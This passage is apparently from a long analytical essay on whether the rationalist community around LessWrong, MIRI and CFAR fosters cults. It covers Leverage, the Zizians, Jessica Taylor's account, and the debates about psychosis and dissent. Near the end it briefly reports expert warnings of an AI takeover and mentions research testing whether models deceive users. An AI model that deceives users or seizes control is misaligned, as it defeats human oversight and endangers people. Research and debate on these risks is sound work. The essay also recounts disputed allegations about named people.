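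Brennan's explanation starts with recruitment. The Sequences, Brennan argues, implicitly promise an art of thinking that will make you brilliant, successful and happy, and one of the few people who shape the future of humanity. Brennan says this promise is false, but it attracts people who want an authority to remake their minds and give them a role in shaping that future. It appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, unemployment or a lack of affordable housing, who also find it hardest to leave a bad group.

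Two habits that rationalists admire can add to the risk. "Taking ideas seriously" means that once you are convinced of something, you work out what follows from it and act on it. "Agency" means pursuing your goals even when that requires doing something unusual or breaking rules. Most people who encounter a strange theory of psychology will do little more than talk about it, but someone with both habits may reorganise their life around it. Rationalists also distrust conventional experts, and those who can't work everything out alone look for somebody who seems to have thought harder. "They do outsource their thinking to others," the AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan, "but not to the typical authorities."

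People then accept greater sacrifices because they believe the stakes are enormous. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice to cure him was therefore worthwhile. Fear of AI can have a similar effect on a larger scale. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort, but few have the skills to get a job in AI safety. Those who can't contribute may join any project that claims to help, or spend years trying to fix whatever in themselves is holding them back. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said that believing such a story gives every action great meaning, which is empowering but can also easily make you obsessed with whether you are a bad person.

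The last part of the explanation is that the bad groups lost outside correction. Their members remembered talking about one another for hours. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let down your comrades. Leverage's research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the sensible groups couldn't restrain the others. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage's staff had to defend their employer at parties and so went to fewer of them.

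Comparison with groups that turned out well best supports this last part. Mike Blume had the vulnerability, the faith and the sense of high stakes when he joined Benton House: he was depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. But his housemates helped him learn practical skills, and he became a programmer who gives to charity. CFAR also worked on people's minds, and in the past it sometimes blurred the lines between teaching, management and therapy. But it mostly tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help.

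Comparing the research groups within Leverage is even more informative, because they shared an employer and much of a culture. Groups with a goal in the outside world, such as the one that launched a cryptocurrency, tended to stay sane, while those that spent their days trying to fix one another's psychology did not. Troubled people may have chosen the inward-looking groups, but the pattern still suggests that what members did all day mattered more than what they had read.

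### Beliefs or coercion?

Brennan notes that many academics think sleep deprivation, isolation and a manipulative leader cause the harm in a cult, and that the doctrine is a rationalisation. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought beliefs were the main cause in their own groups.

Brennan's main example is the Zizians. Brennan says they stabbed their landlord and got into a shootout "really actually" because of an obscure version of decision theory. The theory starts from the reasonable idea that people have nothing to gain by threatening you if they can predict that you will never give in. As Brennan describes it, the Zizians' version is that you should always escalate when threatened. But a landlord who wants his rent probably doesn't know about this policy, and it can only deter people who do.

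Brennan is right that the group argued for this view long before the violence, and that apparently nobody was coercing Snyder. But Brennan concedes that any claim about the group's inner life is speculative, and the article treats as settled some questions that the courts have yet to decide. Prosecutors allege that Lind's killer wanted to silence a witness, which is a common motive that can be explained without decision theory, and the quarrel before the first attack was about rent.

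Former members' accounts can also mislead, because someone who was manipulated into a belief will often remember having been persuaded. In Black Lotus the doctrine was itself a means of control, because followers who thought everyone outside was a selfish liar had little reason to listen to outsiders. At Leverage the group's practices also shaped its beliefs, since long sessions about the mind helped produce the belief in demons. The beliefs may well have been necessary for these groups to go wrong as they did, but they were clearly not enough, since very many people have read about decision theory on LessWrong without hurting anyone.

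### Are there more of these groups than elsewhere?

The case for an unusually high rate is that the community's small social core in the Bay Area has produced at least three groups that did serious harm in about 15 years, one of them linked to six deaths. Most circles of friends and colleagues of that size have produced none. Brennan's figure of perhaps half a dozen strange groups would make the record look worse, although some of those groups seem to have caused no harm.

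The rate depends mainly on how many people you count. Nobody knows the true number, so the community sizes in this table are assumptions. The calculation uses three harmful groups and the four outsiders killed, and for the sake of argument it attributes all four deaths to the community.

| Assumed members | Person-years in 15 years | Harmful groups | Killings per 100,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
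| 2,000 | 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 person-years | 13 |
| 10,000 | 150,000 | 1 per 50,000 person-years | 2.7 |
| 50,000 | 750,000 | 1 per 250,000 person-years | 0.5 |

The national homicide rate in these years was between about four and seven per 100,000. The same four killings therefore put the community's rate at either two or three times the national rate or around a tenth of it. Even the low figure is a weak defence, because we would expect well-educated programmers to be far less violent than the average American.

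Defenders have reason to prefer the larger population, since more than 3,000 people answered the LessWrong survey in 2016 and most readers of a website don't fill in its surveys. But a reader in Warsaw was unlikely to join a debugging session in Berkeley, so for Leverage and Black Lotus the right population is surely closer to the people who lived in the Bay Area scene. The right population for the Zizians is harder to determine, because Snyder may have been drawn in by a blog alone.

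Three groups are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If harmful groups arise independently and at random, a count of three is compatible with long-run averages from about 0.6 to nearly 9 per 15 years. Even if we knew exactly how many members the community had, the rate would still be uncertain by a factor of 14.

A second reply is that the Bay Area has always produced groups like these. The Peoples Temple had its headquarters in San Francisco before more than 900 people died at Jonestown in 1978, and Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat centre on the Californian coast, as one of many places outside rationalism where people become absorbed in the workings of the mind. This suggests that part of the cause is local, or lies in the kind of people who move to California hoping to change themselves. It would excuse the community only if similar Californian groups had similar records, and nobody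 seems to have checked whether they do.

One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists' failures are just more interesting than other people's. That explains the attention to Leverage fairly well, since plenty of small companies have bullying managers and staff who break down, and few people would have heard of this one without the demons. It is a poor explanation for the Zizians, because six deaths in three states, including a border agent's, would have made national news whatever the suspects' background.

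To settle the matter, someone would need to count harmful groups in comparable subcultures, such as meditation centres, activist houses, other Burning Man camps and start-ups whose staff live together, and divide by the number of people in each. Nobody seems to keep such a count. It would also help to know how many group houses and small organisations rationalists have started, because three failures out of 20 would be alarming, but three out of 500 much less so. Without these figures, it is reasonable to suspect that the Bay Area core has a rate well above normal, but there is little basis for extending that suspicion to everyone who reads LessWrong or works on AI safety.

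## Whether the community as a whole fits the description

Most people who read LessWrong have no leader to obey and no group to leave beyond the website itself. The five questions matter mainly for those who work at MIRI or CFAR or live in the Bay Area scene around them. Jessica Taylor, the AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and wrote one of the most detailed accounts of that life. Prompted by Curzi's essay on Leverage, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* on LessWrong in October 2021. She argued that most of what people found shocking about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR in the same years.

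### Authority and deference

Yudkowsky's standing at MIRI was very high. Taylor heard several people say that without him there would have been no real chance of saving the world. When she doubted that human-level AI was close, someone in the community told her that she must think herself better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how well people reason. Salamon, then the head of CFAR, objected that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that disagreement about who the leader was would make it harder for people to act.

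Notes that Taylor added later make both stories look milder. Salamon told her that the worry was about bias, because Vassar was encouraging only downvotes. Taylor also wrote that Yudkowsky would strongly reject the argument that appeals to his superior rationality. Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has kept out of community organising from Benton House to Lightcone, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

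People around Yudkowsky seem to have deferred to him more than he asked them to. That is much better than having a leader who gives orders, but it may not have felt very different to a junior researcher who disagreed. The same thing happened in effective altruism without him. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* excerpts a 2023 Bloomberg report in which a former insider said that people adopted high-status members' views on AI risk to be in "the cool kids group".

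### Secrecy, debugging and dissent

In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI became secretive. It told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, but to describe their projects to an executive who could connect people doing similar work. Many defence contractors have similar rules. But people also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post that estimated when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought an honest public discussion might bring it sooner. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), points out that the secrecy also hid the information anyone would need to judge whether it was necessary, which is the closest thing in her account to Lifton's milieu control.

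The community's jargon is mostly harmless, but "infohazard", meaning information that is dangerous to know or spread, can do what Lifton feared. LaSota once made Taylor promise not to reveal how an associate had died, saying the details were an infohazard. Taylor took years to notice that the word had helped conceal the circumstances of a death. LaSota was on the fringe of the community by then, but MIRI also treated some of its mathematical work on threats and extortion as infohazardous, and Yudkowsky had reacted similarly to Roko's post.

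Taylor's social life was mostly inside the community, and she spent much of it on "debugging", the same kind of work on people's minds that Leverage did. She asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he said yes. (Salamon replied that this was some people's plan, but people usually accepted those who didn't want to change.) Salamon did a lot of the debugging herself, and Taylor heard that CFAR mixed it with disputes that could end in someone leaving the organisation. That would make it hard for people to speak freely about their weaknesses, because the person debugging them might also decide whether they kept their jobs.

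Salamon largely conceded the point about manipulation. In a comment that Taylor quotes, she said she had not lied, but had chosen what to say in a more manipulative way than she let on, and "hoarded information to have more control of people". Because she was in charge, her admission deserves more weight than most of what outsiders have written. But the head of a closed group doesn't usually post such an admission under a former colleague's complaint.

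Other former staff remembered CFAR differently. One said that their friendships with people outside the community had grown stronger while they worked there. Another, who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR and hadn't much enjoyed either, was very confident that Leverage had done more widespread harm, and of a different kind, at least since mid-2017. Taylor herself said that MIRI put less time pressure on its staff than Leverage did. She also disliked calling either place a cult, because ordinary corporations can damage people too.

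The reaction to Taylor's post is a good test of how the community treats dissent. The post's score first rose above 200. Then Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, posted a long comment blaming her breakdown on something else. By the time she wrote her follow-up in December, her post had dropped to 61 and his comment stood at 382. Taylor thought readers had used the comment to discredit her, but they may simply have found it convincing. Nobody deleted her post or stopped her from publishing the second one. LessWrong's staff asked her permission to use the second post to test a voting system that separates agreement from approval. The site's usual system gives established users more votes, which tends to favour established opinions. A member who disagrees risks embarrassment and a low score, but can still make the case in public.

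### What leaving costs

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017 and waited four years to write about it, largely because she was afraid. Around the time of her breakdown, she had imagined a MIRI executive having her killed, though she says she would have bet heavily against it. She also describes how she and others had grown distant from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work was so important. After she left, she had to learn to talk to them again. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, though MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute.

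People who drift away seem to lose very little if they never worked in the community. Some call themselves "post-rationalists" and still go to the same parties. The community occasionally excludes people. Alexander banned Vassar from his blog's meetups, and a community space in Berkeley banned him too. Huxiu's summary of Duncan's essay describes a more serious problem. When sexual relationships overlap with power over jobs, someone may be unable to refuse an advance without losing their whole social circle. This agrees with what women told reporters about the consequences of complaining. Someone with a job and friends outside the community wouldn't face this risk, so the answer to the fourth question depends heavily on how much of a person's life is inside it.

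### The psychiatric crises

Taylor had a psychotic break in autumn 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI. She had taken psychedelics and then lost several nights of sleep. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed parts of the world with her mind, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. At least three other people in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR were in psychiatric hospitals in those years.

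She thinks her work shaped what she feared. MIRI expected its researchers to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that a badly designed AI would torture enormous numbers of people. People she trusted had also told her for more than a year that something as small as a blog post might help destroy the world, which is not far from the delusion that a stray thought could destroy it.

Alexander attributed the psychotic episodes to Vassar's influence. He said that Vassar's circle thought normal society was corrupt and traumatising, and tried to free people from it through harrowing conversations and psychedelic drugs. He also said that most and perhaps all of the people who became psychotic had been involved with this circle or with the Zizians, and that the circle discouraged them from seeing psychiatrists. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this.

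Alexander later added an update after speaking to Vassar, who disputed the account. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017, all in the same part of the community's social network, and Alexander now accepted that Vassar might not have been central to it. He still suspected that Vassar had unintentionally come up with ideas that others then spread, but Vassar denied this.

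Taylor replied that she had taken psychedelics before she knew Vassar well, and that her friends had been in touch with him when they decided she needed hospital treatment. She knew of two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic without much contact with Vassar or LaSota. Another person who had been psychotic in 2017 commented on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that Vassar had nothing to do with causing it. Taylor also had to correct her accusation that Alexander treated talk of demons as a psychiatric emergency, since he had meant psychosis.

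Taylor noticed that if one man can drive people mad by talking to them, as Alexander's theory implies, Leverage's fear of harmful mental objects passing between people looks less silly. Alexander agreed that this was awkward. He avoided calling Vassar's circle a cult because someone would surely produce a checklist that it didn't meet, but he thought that charisma and similar forces had been at work. If he is right, MIRI is less to blame, but the community has produced one more group that harmed people, so his account helps the community less than its popularity suggests.

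Taylor's posts report three psychoses, including her own, between 2017 and 2021 among people who had worked at MIRI. About 30 adults in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder in a given year. If 60 people worked at MIRI during that period, which is a guess, we would expect about 0.1 cases in five years, so three is suggestive. But brief episodes, especially after drugs and lost sleep, are more common than lasting disorders. If they are ten times as common, the expected number is about one, and three is less remarkable. MIRI may also have hired people who were more vulnerable than average. One commenter, who disputed the wider claims, said that no past or present CFAR staff member was known to have had an episode.

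According to SFist's *Possible Suicide Cluster Linked to Zizian Group on Top of Killings* (2025), the San Francisco Chronicle reported in May 2025 on more such crises, describing at least two people whom rationalist ideas had helped push into psychosis or collapse, though they may have been vulnerable already. One had gone to prison for an assault committed during a breakdown, and spoke of the "inherent stress" of concluding that an apocalypse will kill everyone you love. The Chronicle's cases may overlap with Taylor's, so adding them together could count some people twice, but they make it harder to treat her experience as an isolated one.

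These answers describe a high-demand environment around MIRI and CFAR in about 2017, which seriously hurt some of the people in it. They don't describe a cult in the sense used here, because the control was patchy and nobody seems to have directed it. Taylor herself says she doesn't regret going to MIRI instead of Google. There is less public evidence about what either organisation is like now.

### Whether knowing the danger helped

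Yudkowsky warned the community about cults in the Sequences, before LessWrong existed. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), he argued that a group with a noble aim can turn cultish without any hidden flaw, because people naturally favour insiders and resent critics. Resisting this takes constant effort, which he compared to running an air conditioner to keep a house cool in summer. He added that calling your cause "rationality" gives no protection. His opening example was Cade Metz's story about a clique of Wikipedia administrators. Metz reported on Lighthaven for The New York Times 18 years later.

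*Cultish Countercultishness*, from the same month, is about the opposite mistake. Newcomers to an unusual group often ask nervously whether it is a cult, but a "no" is uninformative because a cult would also say no. Yudkowsky advised them to look at what the group does. He also thought that people who badly need reassurance are easier to manipulate, and that fear of looking cultish can put people off odd but worthwhile projects.

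Both essays are still sound, but they don't seem to have protected many people. Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians all formed among people who could easily have read them. Salamon knew the community's literature as well as anyone and still managed people in ways she later regretted. The community put some of the effort the first essay calls for into appearances instead, for example by using the code word "phyg" for "cult".

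We can't see any groups the essays prevented. Yudkowsky's reluctance to run people's lives may come partly from what he had written. Rationalists also warned one another about the Zizians years before the press did. And the community may attract people at unusual risk. One LessWrong commenter's pet theory is that rationalism is good at getting people out of cults, so the community fills up with former cult members who then relapse.

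Brennan's advice is more practical than either essay. It includes keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having several friends who aren't rationalists, and being wary of joining a demanding group if you have nowhere else to go. These precautions would work even for someone who had never thought about cults. Taylor understood group psychology very well, but her colleagues were also her friends and her amateur therapists.

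### The argument on LessWrong

In 2025 a LessWrong user responded to the New York Times article by checking the community against all ten cult warning signs on the first list that Google returned. The list is mostly about an unaccountable leader, intolerance of criticism, secret finances and abuse. The user found that only one sign applied, the feeling of never being "good enough", and admitted to feeling that way too. The user argued that rationalists have no leadership to obey and that effective altruists have offered prizes for the best criticism of their movement.

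The point about prizes is good, since few groups pay people to attack them. But the user asked who was in charge of the whole community, and the answer is most reassuring at that level. Someone at MIRI in 2017 with the same list would have found its questions about dissent harder to answer. The user "confidently" denied that abuse victims are ostracised, but offered no evidence against the women who say they were. The sign about "records, books, articles" documenting a group's abuses refers to exposés of the group, but the user misread it as referring to the group's complaints about its critics. There are plenty of exposés of rationalists, so that sign applies too, though it would also apply to the Catholic Church and most large companies.

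A commenter replied that the post's argument would also clear Mormonism, because every Mormon believes that Mormonism isn't a cult. This is a fair objection to testimony about how a community feels to its members, but not to facts an outsider can check, such as the prizes. The commenter added that defending yourself on technical grounds is what a threatening group would do. That standard leaves an innocent group no way to answer the charge, as another user complained.

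*Yes, Rationalism is a Cult* took the other side but defined a cult differently, as an ideology that wins support through "anti-epistemology", meaning habits that keep believers from noticing contradictions in their beliefs. One example was LessWrong's voting system, which can bury unwelcome ideas. Another was the philosopher Peter Singer's drowning-child thought experiment, which effective altruists use to persuade newcomers that they should help distant strangers as readily as a child in front of them. The author thought that many people accept this conclusion without noticing that it conflicts with what they really want. The author also thought that these habits arose for good reasons and that rationalism is therefore a cult by accident. On a ten-point scale of cultishness, the author gave rationalism five, Mormonism nine and mathematics zero, but admitted that the numbers were more or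 less random.

Commenters pointed out that the definition fits nearly every group, including a supermarket that claims to have the best prices. The author agreed but answered that rationalism matters more because it can change someone's career or cost them a fifth of their wealth. That shows only that its arguments have large effects, and medical schools and armies change people's lives too. The definition also leaves out leaders, control and harm, so a group could meet it without mistreating anybody.

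One commenter made a better criticism, which was that cults mostly work by getting people to believe what the leader or everyone else says, and rationalists do have widely shared beliefs that nobody has proved. The commenter thought rationalists were far from a full cult, but argued that being as cultish as the average group isn't good enough for people whose whole purpose is to find the truth. That standard is reasonable because rationalists set it for themselves.

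### The forecast of catastrophe

Al-Sibai's *AI Safety Advocate Linked to Multiple Murders* quotes Salamon herself telling The New York Times in 2025 that people talk as if AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody, and that this is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". The community's gatherings can also strongly resemble those of a doomsday religion. Huxiu's translation of Duncan's essay describes one in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025, with nearly 500 people, a choir of 28, a specially written liturgy and chandeliers going out one by one.

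Salamon was talking about how the belief affects people, and Taylor's account supports her. But the belief can be true even if it is dangerous to hold in a small, intense group.

Taylor gives an example from early 2017, when a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and MIRI's leaders came to similar views. Taylor disagreed, and felt that people were pressing a party line on her. The forecast, which covers 2022 to 2032, looks much more plausible now than it did to her then, but the pressure was bad for her whether or not the forecast turns out to be right.

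It also matters whether people outside the community reach the same conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, Forbes Australia, 2026). At the same event Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano has long written for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so his warning is less independent than Hinton's. Hinton must have heard most of the community's arguments by now, but nobody in Berkeley controls his housing, friends or income, and he is well qualified to reject a bad argument about neural networks. He could still be wrong, as could the many experts who are less worried.

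The cult charge therefore has very little bearing on an AI-safety researcher who has no tie to LessWrong. A researcher who tests whether models deceive their users is doing work that others can repeat, regardless of who first worried about the problem, although Gyges calls such people a smokescreen. Someone who suspects a particular laboratory of being a cult can ask the five questions about that laboratory. Jacob Coxon lost shares that were two months from vesting when he left Anthropic. But within hours of his public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly confirmed that people inside the company believe AI might kill everyone.
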